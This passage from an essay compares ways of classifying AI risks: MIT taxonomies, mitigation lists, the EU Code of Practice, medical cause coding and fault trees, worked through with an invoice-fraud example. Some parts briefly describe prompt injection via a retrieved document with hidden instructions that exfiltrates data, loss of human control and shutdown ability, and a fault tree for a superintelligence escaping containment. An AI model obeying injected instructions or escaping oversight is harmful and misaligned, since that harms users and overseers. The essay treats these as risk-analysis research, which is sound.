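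Responsibility can also get lost when several people share it, which Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink". The agent's developer might assume that an employee checks every payment, while the employee assumes that the agent has already done so. Sharing responsibility can also help, because one person may catch what another misses. To tell which is happening, the firm needs to know whether the employee's check still works when the agent fails, and a tick beside each risk doesn't record that.

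### Forty frauds and no robustness failures

Suppose the firm uses single-label coding and files all 40 payments as fraud. Its annual report then shows 40 frauds and no robustness failures, although a more robust agent would have prevented 30 of the losses. A manager who reads the report might cut the budget for testing the agent or decide it is reliable enough to release payments without an employee's approval.

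The fraud label could still lead to a good decision. A fraud specialist might ask the bank to check payees' names, which would stop all 40 payments. An engineer who saw 30 robustness failures and 10 security flaws would be more likely to repair the agent and the software. Those repairs would also prevent all the losses, but they could easily take longer and cost more.

The bank's check protects only payments. If the firm later uses the same agent to review contracts, the agent will be just as easy to deceive, and the firm's records will not show this weakness. The zero for robustness failures is the most misleading figure in the report. A dash would be more accurate, because nobody checked the cases filed as fraud for robustness failures.

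### Lists of safeguards

Researchers have also classified the safeguards themselves. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents. It counts any step that makes a risk less likely or less damaging as a mitigation. Its AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Share of mitigations | Invented example at the invoice firm |
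|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 30% | Require two people to authorise large payments |
| Technical and security | 12% | Repair the software flaw |
| Operational process | 36% | Test the agent with forged invoices |
| Transparency and accountability | 21% | Tell other companies that use the agent about the fraud |

Sixteen mitigations, or 2 percent, didn't fit any category. The share of mitigations in each category is no better a guide to priorities than the share of risks. Two documents, from NIST and the UK government, supplied 45 percent of the mitigations, so the figures partly reflect how finely those two organisations divided their advice. Saeri and colleagues warn that a mitigation's frequency doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it.

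The taxonomy groups mitigations by the stage in an AI system's life and by whether they act on technology or on people, rather than by cause or harm. The team tried several groupings, including one by the risk each mitigation addresses, and chose this one because it accommodated the most mitigations. The result is a useful inventory, but an engineer who looks under "testing and auditing" will find 127 mitigations and no indication of which failures each would catch.

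Much of the information needed to match mitigations to risks already exists. Seven of the 13 documents, which supplied 539 of the 831 mitigations, explicitly link mitigations to risks. Two others make the link implicitly, for instance by naming a risk in the description of a mitigation, and four don't make it at all. Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks "a critical next step".

The value of such a map will depend on its list of risks. The Unified Control Framework, one of the 13 documents, links a system for validating an AI's alignment to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, which is a cause. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues also attaches safeguards to causes, since it links measures to risk sources. If researchers instead attached safeguards to all 24 MIT subdomains, the invoice firm's approval step could appear under fraud, weak robustness and overreliance,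 and again look like three safeguards.

The AI Risk Navigator, a prototype from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, connects the initiative's data on risks, incidents and mitigations. Its guidance for AI assistants using the data is to distinguish mitigations from evidence that they work. This is good advice for people too, since a link between a safeguard and a risk may reflect only what someone hoped the safeguard would do.

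### What organisations did after incidents

The mitigation taxonomy came from documents that recommend safeguards. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extended it with responses to real incidents. The study took 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, paired each entry with one news article, and used a language model to extract the reported responses. The model found responses in about 70 percent of the entries and gave each of these up to five labels.

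The team added nine subcategories, most of them in four new categories: restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. They found denial in 3 to 4 percent of the classified entries in each database. Denial is not a safeguard, and the team keeps it separate from what they call constructive risk controls.

The extension still sorts responses by type of action, but some of its categories roughly match positions in the causal chain. Restricting a system changes the mechanism that leads to harm, while compensation addresses harm that has already happened. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline said it would update the chatbot, which might prevent similar mistakes. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 in compensation for the original mistake.

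Responses don't always address every cause. Popchanovska and colleagues examined five entries about lawyers who had filed briefs citing court cases that AI tools had made up. All five entries report action by a court, including a $5,000 fine in New York and an order for two firms in California to pay $31,000. The courts acted on the lawyers' failure to check the citations, but none of the entries reports a restriction on the AI systems that made up the cases.

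That may well have been the right choice, since a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, while a model's tendency to make things up is much harder to remove. This can't be confirmed from the labels, because Popchanovska and colleagues don't measure whether responses worked. News articles also report lawsuits more often than fixes made inside a company, so developers may have made changes that the data don't include.

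Counting labels would overstate the number of responses because one response can have more than one label. Court-ordered damages, for instance, count as both a court intervention and a financial remedy. Under the team's rules, a regulator's fine counts only as legal action, yet one of their worked examples labels a $10 million fine as both legal action and financial remedies. The model that assigned the labels was given only the names of the subcategories, not the definitions or these rules. Two people who labelled 300 entries with the same instructions agreed on 66 percent of the labels that either of them used.

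### The case for flat lists

Most of these problems arise after somebody has found a risk. A flat list works well as a checklist for finding risks. Slattery and colleagues built the repository partly because some companies' plans address relatively few risks.

Missing a risk can cost far more than reading an unnecessary heading. Suppose an engineer at the invoice firm spends two hours on one extra heading, which costs $200, and has a 1 percent chance of finding the weakness that costs the firm $300,000 a year. The expected saving is $3,000, or 15 times the cost. If the heading duplicates another, the firm loses $200.

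Overlap between headings can be an advantage. If an engineer has a 50 percent chance of noticing a weakness under "robustness" and an independent 50 percent chance under "fraud", the chance of noticing it at least once is 75 percent. With only one of these headings, the chance would be 50 percent.

A mixed list also works for people who know different parts of the causal chain. A finance director looking for fraud and an engineer looking for robustness will both find an entry they recognise. Shared descriptions can expose misunderstandings. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance.

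Finally, a list can include a risk before anyone knows how it would happen. An analyst needs at least a rough idea of the steps to draw a causal chain. A scheme that required a causal chain for every entry would favour familiar risks such as fraud over newer ones such as failures among interacting AI agents.

These are strong reasons to use flat lists to find and discuss risks, but much weaker reasons to use them to set budgets. The invoice firm could use the list to find its risks, then trace the causal chain for each serious one before buying a safeguard. This would take more work, so a small firm might reasonably do it only for its largest losses.

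The MIT studies don't measure whether people choose worse safeguards when they use a mixed list. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders can reliably classify new risks with their taxonomies, and the Delphi study didn't assess which mitigations would work. Researchers could test the effect on safeguards directly and fairly simply by giving two groups of managers the same 40 fraudulent payments and the same budget. They would show one group the category totals and the other the causal chains, then compare how much of the $400,000 each group's safeguards would save. If the groups did equally well, the missing chains would matter much less in practice than they seem to in theory.

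## Recording causes and harms on separate axes

The smallest change that would fix a mixed list is to divide its categories into two columns, one for causes and one for harms. Every risk or incident then gets one entry from each column. On the MIT list, the eight mechanisms and three misuse events would go in the cause column and the seven harms in the harm column. This would first require splitting or reassigning the six unclear subdomains. For instance, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" would become two causes.

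Slattery and colleagues already classify most risks twice, but neither of their taxonomies can serve as one of these columns. The Causal Taxonomy has no entry for weak robustness, and the Domain Taxonomy mixes causes and harms.

### The invoice firm's grid

The invoice firm needs a rule for choosing one cause when two contributed to the same loss. Suppose it records whichever of its own defences failed first. In 30 of the 40 cases, the agent accepted the forgery before the employee saw it, so the firm would record weak robustness as the cause. In the other 10, it would record the security flaw.

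| Cause | Financial loss | Loss of privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Overreliance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security flaw | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The rows and the columns both add up to 40. Unlike single-label coding, the grid records the loss and its cause separately, so a robustness failure is still recorded when the loss is labeled as fraud.

If the grid recorded losses in dollars, the firm could also see that a more robust agent is worth its price of $350,000 a year. The row for weak robustness would include both the $300,000 in fraudulent payments and the $80,000 lost through leaked bank details, for a total of $380,000.

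The zero for overreliance is misleading. An attentive employee would have stopped 30 of the payments, but the agent always failed first. If the firm recorded the last defence to fail instead of the first, the total would still be 40, but those 30 would move to overreliance and weak robustness would fall to zero.

### Separate taxonomies for AI harms and risk sources

Gipiškis and colleagues suggested using one taxonomy for harms and another for risk sources in an appendix to their 2024 catalogue of risk sources. They object that the MIT repository's two taxonomies are "not cleanly separated by cause and effect", citing the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations as an example.

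The taxonomy of risk sources has five dimensions. Three (who acted, whether the act was intentional, and whether the risk emerged before or after deployment) closely follow the MIT Causal Taxonomy. A fourth separates isolated failures, where the harm matches the fault, from system failures, where parts can cause harm together even though each works as intended.

The fifth dimension, technical attributes, fills a gap by separating risks that come from what an AI system can do from risks that come from what it fails to do. The failures are divided into more specific ones, including poor robustness against adversaries, which is the invoice agent's flaw. None of these covers the employee who approves payments without reading them, because they include only faults in the AI. The nearest match is "combination of humans and AI" in the dimension for who acted.

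Gipiškis and colleagues intend the entries within each dimension not to overlap, but they admit that a capability can be hard to distinguish from a failure. For example, a model that produces falsehoods may be skilled at writing fiction or may be getting facts wrong.

Chin, who also worked on the catalogue, later expanded the scheme to seven dimensions and listed safeguards for the entries in each. For example, developers can check who their customers are to guard against intentional harm, and investigate the causes of past incidents to guard against unintentional harm. Two of the dimensions describe effects, namely whether the harm reaches outsiders and whether it is direct or indirect. Mixing causes and effects is not a problem in this scheme, because each dimension is a separate column and every risk gets an entry in all of them.

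### Testing the list of harms

Gipiškis and colleagues want their harm taxonomy to leave out all causal factors. One of its two branches covers direct harms from what AI systems produce or do, and the other covers "negative externalities", such as the environmental damage from making and running the hardware. The branch for direct harms has 18 entries at its lowest level. The table below sorts them by the test applied earlier to the MIT subdomains, which counts an entry as a harm if, by definition, it leaves somebody or something worse off.

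| Sort | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Child harm; self-harm; economic harm; discrimination and bias; privacy | 5 |
| Acts | Cyberattacks; political usage; deception; manipulation; criminal activities | 5 |
| Kinds of content | Violence and extremism; hate and toxicity; sexual content; dangerous content | 4 |
| Things that could be damaged | Financial markets; critical infrastructure; other physical systems | 3 |
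| Tools | Autonomous weapons | 1 |

Some of these placements could change, since hateful content arguably hurts the people who read it, but even then only about a third of the entries would count as harms. The invoice fraud fits three of the 18 entries: deception (the catalogue's own example is fraud), economic harm and criminal activities. A firm that ticked all three for each payment would have 120 tags for 40 payments, which is worse than the 110 it got from a list that didn't try to separate causes from harms.

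Gipiškis and colleagues inherited part of the mixture of causes and harms by taking most of the direct harms from two earlier lists, one of which was NIST's mixed list for generative AI.

The rest comes from their definition of harm as "a negative event or negative social development" that involves damage or loss. A cyberattack that does damage fits this definition, so the list is consistent with it. The drawback is that the list records the event and its result as one item. The externalities are labelled better. "Environmental harms from energy usage", for example, includes both the harm and its cause.

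Gipiškis and colleagues write that there is "no obvious best way" to organise a long list of risk sources, and that completeness matters more than organisation. Their catalogue keeps its thematic headings and includes "damage to critical infrastructure" as a risk source. That position is reasonable for a checklist, but less convincing for anyone who wants to add up the entries or use them to set a budget.

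### Two EU texts on systemic risk

The EU has published one list that mixes causes and harms and another that separates them more. The mixed list is in a recital of the AI Act, a passage that explains the law but creates no duties by itself. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page has the full text. Its first two sentences mostly keep effects and causes apart. Systemic risks include negative effects on public health, safety and democratic processes, and they "are influenced by conditions of misuse, model reliability, model fairness and model security", among other factors. The third sentence lists concerns identified by "international approaches", and this list includes both causes, such as alignment problems and hacking capabilities, and harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

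The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. An appendix to its safety chapter lists five "distinct but in some cases overlapping" types of risk: to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Each type is named after what could be harmed. A separate part of the appendix lists 37 sources of systemic risk, divided into a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), and its affordances and other circumstances, such as its access to tools. The Code's definition of a source closely follows the one in ISO 31000.

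The table compares the exact wording for five concerns from the recital's third sentence.

| Concern | Recital 110 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Source: "misalignment with human intent" |
| Hacking | "offensive cyber capabilities" | Source: "offensive cyber capabilities" |
| Self-copying | "making copies of themselves" | Source: "capabilities to self-replicate" |
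| Bias | "harmful bias and discrimination" | Source: "discriminatory bias"; also, under the types of risk, "non-discrimination" |
| Privacy | "harming privacy" | Under the types of risk: "privacy and the protection of personal data" |

The final part of the appendix doesn't maintain this separation. It specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These are mostly events or mechanisms. Loss of control, for instance, means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could happen before anybody gets hurt.

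The Code sets out what a provider must do after naming a risk. Suppose a company finds that its new model is good at hacking. The recital names this capability but gives no procedure for assessing it. If the company has signed the Code, it must treat the capability as a possible source of risk and consider other sources, such as weak human oversight. It must then write scenarios of how the risk might materialise (say, an attack that cuts power to hospitals), model the pathways, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It must report the results to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market.

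Most of this extra work comes from the duty to write scenarios and model pathways. The two lists supply only the ends of each pathway. The Code also uses causes to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because signatories must normally define their risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". This makes sense, since a company can test a capability before release but can't observe a harm that hasn't happened.

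The Code has some force even for companies that haven't signed it. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, it informs how the Commission judges the other methods these companies use to comply. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026.

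But shared categories haven't made the providers' evidence comparable. GovAI finds that evaluations of biological risk are still hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena adds that providers don't have to disclose how they decide what "safe" means or when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy of those decisions.

### How medicine codes injuries and deaths

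Medicine has separated causes from harms for much longer. Since 1948, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has had separate codes for the nature of an injury and its external cause. In the tenth revision, S72.0 is a fracture of the neck of the thigh bone, W01 is a fall from slipping or tripping on level ground, and V03 is a pedestrian's collision with a car or van. A patient who breaks a hip in either accident gets S72.0. A hospital can use the injury code to plan surgery, but a city council needs the cause code to choose between mending pavements and slowing traffic.

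Deaths need a further rule, because doctors often report several conditions for one death. Suppose a woman trips at home, breaks her hip, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies. Her doctor writes the pneumonia on the first line of the death certificate, the fracture on the second and the fall on the third, with each condition due to the one below it. For the main statistics, coders select a single underlying cause, in this case the fall. The ICD defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death", or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced a fatal injury.

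Every death has exactly one underlying cause, so the totals for all causes add up to the number of deaths. Choosing the first event in the sequence as the underlying cause is also useful for public health, because preventing the fall would have prevented everything after it.

The rule leaves a lot out of the table of underlying causes, including the woman's fracture and pneumonia. In the United States in 2021, diabetes was the underlying cause of about 103,000 deaths, but doctors mentioned it on about 399,000 death certificates. An official who looked only at underlying causes would see about a quarter of the deaths that doctors thought diabetes had contributed to.

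A single cause code also fails to record joint causes. The underlying-cause code for an accidental overdose of narcotics doesn't distinguish heroin from fentanyl, so American statisticians identify the drugs from additional codes on the same record. If someone dies after taking both, they count the death under each drug, so the figures for individual drugs add up to more than the number of deaths.

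Health statisticians therefore publish totals by underlying cause and counts of every cause mentioned, only the first of which can be added up. An AI incident database could do the same. The invoice firm would report 40 leading causes, 30 of them weak robustness and 10 the security flaw. It would list contributing causes separately, with overreliance counted 30 times and a note that these counts shouldn't be added together.

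The firm shouldn't copy the medical rule for choosing the leading cause, though, because a selection rule has to suit the people who will act on the figures. Under the medical rule, the underlying cause of a death from a stab wound is the assault, so the cause of all 40 losses would be criminals sending forged invoices. That is true and might help the police, but it wouldn't help the firm choose between a better agent and a software repair.

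The ICD's eleventh revision, in effect since 2022, has three axes for harm to patients from their treatment: the harm, its source and the way the source caused it. For example, a coder can record internal bleeding, a blood-thinning drug and an overdose, then join the three codes in a cluster to show that they belong to the same case. An AI incident database would need something close to this to record a harm, a mechanism and an event.

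### What a second axis costs

Coding on two axes takes longer, and the information is often missing. Slattery and colleagues could not answer their causal questions for about one risk in seven. Harms could be even harder to code, because many of the repository's risks are mechanisms, and a document that warns of weak robustness may never mention what it could lead to. A coder would then have to guess the harm or write "not stated". Writing "not stated" is better, because it would show how much of the literature describes causes without naming the harms.

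Two coders also have more chances to disagree when they record cause and harm separately. The MIT coding pilot scored each classification separately. If two coders agreed on the cause of 80 percent of incidents and, independently, on the harm in 80 percent, they would agree on both for 64 percent of incidents.

Large AI companies can handle the extra work. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A small firm with one payment agent might reasonably decide that two columns are enough.

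Every added dimension also multiplies the number of cells. Eleven causes and seven harms make 77 cells, so the repository's 1,500 or so classified risks would average about 20 per cell. The five dimensions that Gipiškis and colleagues propose for risk sources allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 72, combinations. Crossing these with the 23 lowest-level entries in their harm taxonomy gives 1,656 cells, more than there are classified risks. Most would be empty, and an empty cell could mean that the combination is impossible, hasn't happened yet, or hasn't been looked for.

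Two axes also can't show joint causes unless the table includes categories for them. The firm could add a row for "weak robustness and overreliance together", which would keep the total at 40 and still record the employee's failure. Giving every cause and combination of causes its own row is manageable with three causes, which need seven rows, but eleven causes would need 2,047.

Even the combined row wouldn't record which failure came first or whether the criminals needed both. If either the agent or the employee could release a payment alone, the firm's grid would look the same, but a more robust agent would prevent none of the 30 losses.

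## Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a single unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It can record whether the criminals needed both failures or only one, which the invoice firm's grid leaves out. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the method in 1962 to study the safety of the launch control system for the Minuteman missile.

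Other industries adopted fault tree analysis unevenly. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which put the agency off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first large-scale application of fault trees.

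### Building the tree

The analyst starts by choosing the top event and deciding how far the analysis should reach. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) uses a telephone as an example. If the bell is too quiet to hear from another room, the analyst can study the telephone alone, but if there is static on the line, the analysis has to include the wires outside the house. The analyst also has to decide when to stop splitting causes into smaller ones. If the goal is to calculate a probability, it makes sense to stop at failures for which data exist.

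The invoice firm could choose "the firm pays a forged invoice" as its top event and assume that a forged invoice arrives. Every probability in the tree would then be per forged invoice. The police would probably draw a wider boundary that includes the criminals.

The next step is to write down what could directly cause the top event, then what could cause each of those causes, and to join them with gates. An event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens. An event above an OR gate happens if at least one thing below it does. The firm's tree has one gate of each kind:

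- **The firm pays a forged invoice** (OR)
  - The approval process fails (AND)
    - The agent accepts the forgery: 0.10
    - The employee approves the payment: 0.30
  - Criminals exploit the software flaw: 0.01

The analyst can use the finished tree to list the minimal cut sets, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of basic events that result in the top event. The firm's tree has two: the agent's mistake together with the employee's approval, and the software flaw by itself. All three failures together would also lead to a payment, but that set isn't minimal, because the mistake and the approval would lead to one without the flaw. Minimal cut sets are similar to the "sufficient causes" that epidemiologists use.

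The list of cut sets is useful even without numbers. A cut set with one member is a warning, because that event alone is enough to cause the top event. To prevent the top event, the firm has to block at least one member of every cut set. Buying a robust agent and training the employee would not be enough, because the software flaw would remain.

### Calculating the probability

The simplest formulas assume that the failures are independent, so that one failure makes the other neither more nor less likely. For two causes, A and B:

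- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The formula for the OR gate is 1 minus the chance that neither cause occurs. Each additional cause adds another term to multiply.

The firm's approval process fails with a probability of 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.03. The probability of the top event is 1 − (0.97 × 0.99), or 0.0397. With 1,000 forgeries a year, the firm should expect to pay about 40 of them.

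Halving the share of forgeries the agent accepts, from 10 percent to 5, would reduce the firm's fraudulent payments to about 25 a year. Halving the chance that criminals exploit the flaw would reduce them to about 35, so improving the agent prevents about three times as many payments. Per percentage point, though, the flaw matters more. Lowering the agent's error rate from 10 to 9 percent prevents 3 payments a year, while lowering the chance of exploitation from 1 percent to zero prevents nearly 10, because exploiting the flaw always leads to a payment and most of the agent's mistakes don't.

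The choice of gate can matter more than any of the numbers. If the firm's rules let either the agent or the employee release a payment alone, the AND gate becomes an OR gate, and the firm pays about 376 forgeries a year instead of 40.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) has an AI example that shows how easily the gates become unclear. The top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The causes are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight to detect them OR AI that delivers the disinformation to persuadable voters OR algorithms that amplify it. Without brackets, AND conventionally comes before OR, so targeting voters would be enough to destabilise an election even if there were no fakes. More plausibly, the campaign needs convincing fakes, a failure to detect them, and at least one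 way of spreading them. If each of the four causes had an independent 50 percent chance, the probability of the top event would be 81 percent on the literal reading and 19 percent on the plausible one.

### One payment, one count

Multi-label coding gave the firm 110 tags for 40 payments. A fault tree avoids this because it counts occurrences of the top event, and each payment counts as one, however many causes it had.

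The OR gate also corrects for overlap between the routes. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, which is too high by 0.0003, the chance that a forgery would have succeeded by both routes. That would happen about once every three years. Adding is a fair approximation for such small probabilities, but not for large ones. If a firm has a 60 percent chance of fraud and an independent 50 percent chance of a power cut, the OR gate gives an 80 percent chance of at least one, while adding gives 110 percent, which is impossible.

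In a fault tree, mechanisms sit at the bottom, the events they lead to are in the middle, and the harm is either the top event or something that follows from it, like the missing $10,000. The MIT repository lists lack of robustness, overreliance, security vulnerabilities and fraud side by side, but a fault tree would put the first three at the bottom and fraud at the top. These positions would change if the firm chose a different top event.

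Analysts also have to restate mechanisms as events. "Weak robustness" is a condition, and it has no probability until someone turns it into an event such as "the agent accepts a forgery". This is good discipline for an engineer, but it is much harder to do for mechanisms such as competitive dynamics or governance failure, which are matters of degree.

### Failures that go together

The figure of 40 payments depends on the assumption that forgeries which fool the agent are no more likely than others to fool the employee. This is doubtful, because a good copy of a real supplier's invoice might fool both, and an employee who trusts the agent may look less carefully at anything it has accepted.

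Without the assumption of independence, the formula for the AND gate is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Suppose the employee approves 80 percent of the forgeries that the agent has accepted. The approval process then fails with a probability of 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.08, and the probability of the top event is 1 − (0.92 × 0.99), or 0.0892. The firm would pay about 89 forgeries a year and lose $892,000, more than twice the original estimate.

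The firm could make this mistake even if its measurements were right. If it tested the agent and the employee separately, each on a random sample of forgeries, it could correctly find error rates of 10 and 30 percent. But it couldn't tell from these rates how often both accept the same forgery. The employee might accept none of the forgeries that fool the agent, or all of them, so the firm might pay anywhere from 10 to 109 forgeries a year. To find out, it would have to test the employee on forgeries that the agent had already accepted.

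| Repair | Payments a year if the failures are independent | Payments a year if 80% of forgeries that fool the agent also fool the employee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 89 |
| Halve the agent's error rate | 25 | 50 |
| Halve the chance of exploiting the flaw | 35 | 85 |

Halving the agent's error rate is the better of the two repairs in both columns, but it saves about $150,000 a year in one and $400,000 in the other. If the upgrade cost $250,000 a year, the firm would lose about $100,000 a year in the first case and gain about $150,000 in the second. Which case applies depends on a number the firm may never have measured.

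### A tree for a superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree for a much more speculative event. Their top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it is powerful enough to dominate the world. The tree joins six conditions with AND gates, so the catastrophe happens only if all six hold:

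- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because they consider many of the values too uncertain without much more research. The result would be sensitive to these values. If each condition had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.6 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 53 percent. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. A developer rushing to beat a competitor might neglect both containment and safe goals, just as a good forgery might fool both the agent and the employee. Anyone who fills in the numbers should therefore estimate each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.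 Treating the conditions as independent can make the outcome look far too improbable, especially when many are joined by AND gates.

The choice of top event involves a value judgement, as Barrett and Baum acknowledge. For their model, they assume that humanity losing control of its future to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself, but the EU's Code of Practice counts loss of control as a systemic risk. If loss of control were the top event, the three conditions about goals and deterrence would be removed, and the 1.6 percent would rise to 12.5 percent.

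The most original part of the tree is a gate labelled "AND/OR?", which Barrett and Baum use where nobody knows how the causes combine. People could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, during that process, or both. If either attempt would be enough, the goals end up unsafe only when both attempts fail, so the gate should be AND. If both attempts have to succeed, a single failure leaves the goals unsafe, so the gate should be OR. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 4 percent with the AND gate and 36 percent with the OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate. If the two are considered equally likely, the overall chance is 20 percent.

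Stating doubt about which gate to use is more honest than choosing one and hiding the doubt, but other gates in Barrett and Baum's model need the same care. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the measures for containing a superintelligence fail, then restate this as an AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. If each failure had an independent 50 percent chance, containment would fail 75 percent of the time under the first wording and 25 percent under the second.

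Fault trees also grow quickly. Barrett and Baum distinguish three approaches humans could take to make an AI's goals safe, five ways each could fail (such as a flaw in the theory or a coding error), and two periods in which the failure could occur. That makes 30 basic events under one of the six conditions, and each would need its own probability.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers usually use fault trees as part of probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems and includes a spreadsheet to guide assessors.

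The procedure begins with a taxonomy of four top-level categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, domain knowledge is what it knows, and affordances are the inputs and surroundings that let it act, such as access to the internet. Impact domains are the parts of the world where harm occurs, including individuals, society and the biosphere. The first three describe where a pathway starts and the fourth describes where it ends, so the taxonomy separates causes from harms more clearly than the MIT list does. Wisakanto and colleagues let categories overlap because they want assessors to find as many hazards as possible. They also tell assessors to look for harm from both incompetence, such as an agent accepting forged invoices, and competence, such as an agent being able to forge them.

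Assessors then connect the two ends with a pathway of six elements. One of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples is an attack on an AI system that looks up information in a collection of documents. This attack is similar enough to the invoice fraud to compare the two.

| Element | The document attack | The invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system can add outside documents to its collection | The agent can process outside invoices |
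| Hazard near the source | An attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions | Criminals send a forged invoice |
| Intermediate step | The system stores the document | The agent accepts the invoice |
| How the risk spreads | The system retrieves the document during routine work and follows the instructions | The employee relies on the agent's decision |
| Hazard near the harm | The system sends sensitive data to an outsider | The firm pays the invoice |
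| Where the harm occurs | People's privacy and security | The firm's finances |

Assessors can build a pathway forwards from the source or backwards from the harm, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend fault trees for working backwards. To estimate the likelihood of a misuse scenario, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if somebody does. Because each later chance is conditional on the step before, this method avoids the mistake of treating the agent's and the employee's errors as independent, provided assessors estimate the conditional chances well.

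They rarely have data for this, so the procedure uses broad bands instead of exact figures, from better than 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion. A table then combines the likelihood band with one of six severity levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9. Broad bands make sense for events that have never happened, but they are too coarse for the invoice firm. Chances of 4 and 9 percent per forgery would both fall in the band just below the top one, even though the difference is worth almost $500,000 a year.

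When several scenarios fall under the same heading, the spreadsheet reports the highest risk level among them. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this so that averaging wouldn't dilute the worst scenarios. It also prevents double counting, because describing a scenario twice doesn't raise the result. But it ignores the combined risk of separate dangers. Ten independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 1 percent chance, give a 9.6 percent chance of at least one, but the highest single figure is still 1 percent. Taking the maximum assumes that all the scenarios overlap completely, which is the most optimistic assumption an analyst could make about the Delphi survey's 18 risks.

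Touzet and colleagues praise the framework for combining scenarios and estimates, two things most other work on AI risk keeps apart. But the framework has had little practical testing. The 2025 version of the spreadsheet was an alpha release in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues were still planning to publish case studies.

### Causes that nobody thought of

A fault tree includes only the routes that its author has imagined. If the firm's criminals had a third route with a 2 percent chance of success, the firm would pay about 59 forgeries a year, and the original tree would give no sign of 19 of them. Jackson and colleagues point out that traditional risk assessment assumes that people can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption works for a reactor with well-understood parts, but much less well for AI systems that do many different things in uncontrolled surroundings.

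Wisakanto and colleagues add that engineers can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid. They compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Unlike a faulty valve, an AI system might also look for new routes to its goal.

Barrett and Baum add "other" branches throughout their tree to cover unknown routes. These are useful reminders, but it is hard to assign a probability or a safeguard to a branch with no content. The only route to human-level AI that their tree names is a network of AI systems. A general AI that grew out of a language model, which now seems a far more obvious route, would fall under "other AGI".

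Because of such gaps, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many current estimates of AI risk as lower bounds. A lower bound can still help people compare safeguards. It can also show that a system is too dangerous, if it is already above the acceptable limit, but it can't show that a system is safe.

### Harms without a top event

The top event of a fault tree either happens or doesn't, which suits a forged payment but not a gradual harm like rising inequality. An analyst could set a threshold, such as the richest 1 percent receiving a quarter of all income. But then a rise in that share from 15 to 24.9 percent would count as no harm, and a further rise of 0.1 points would count as the full harm.

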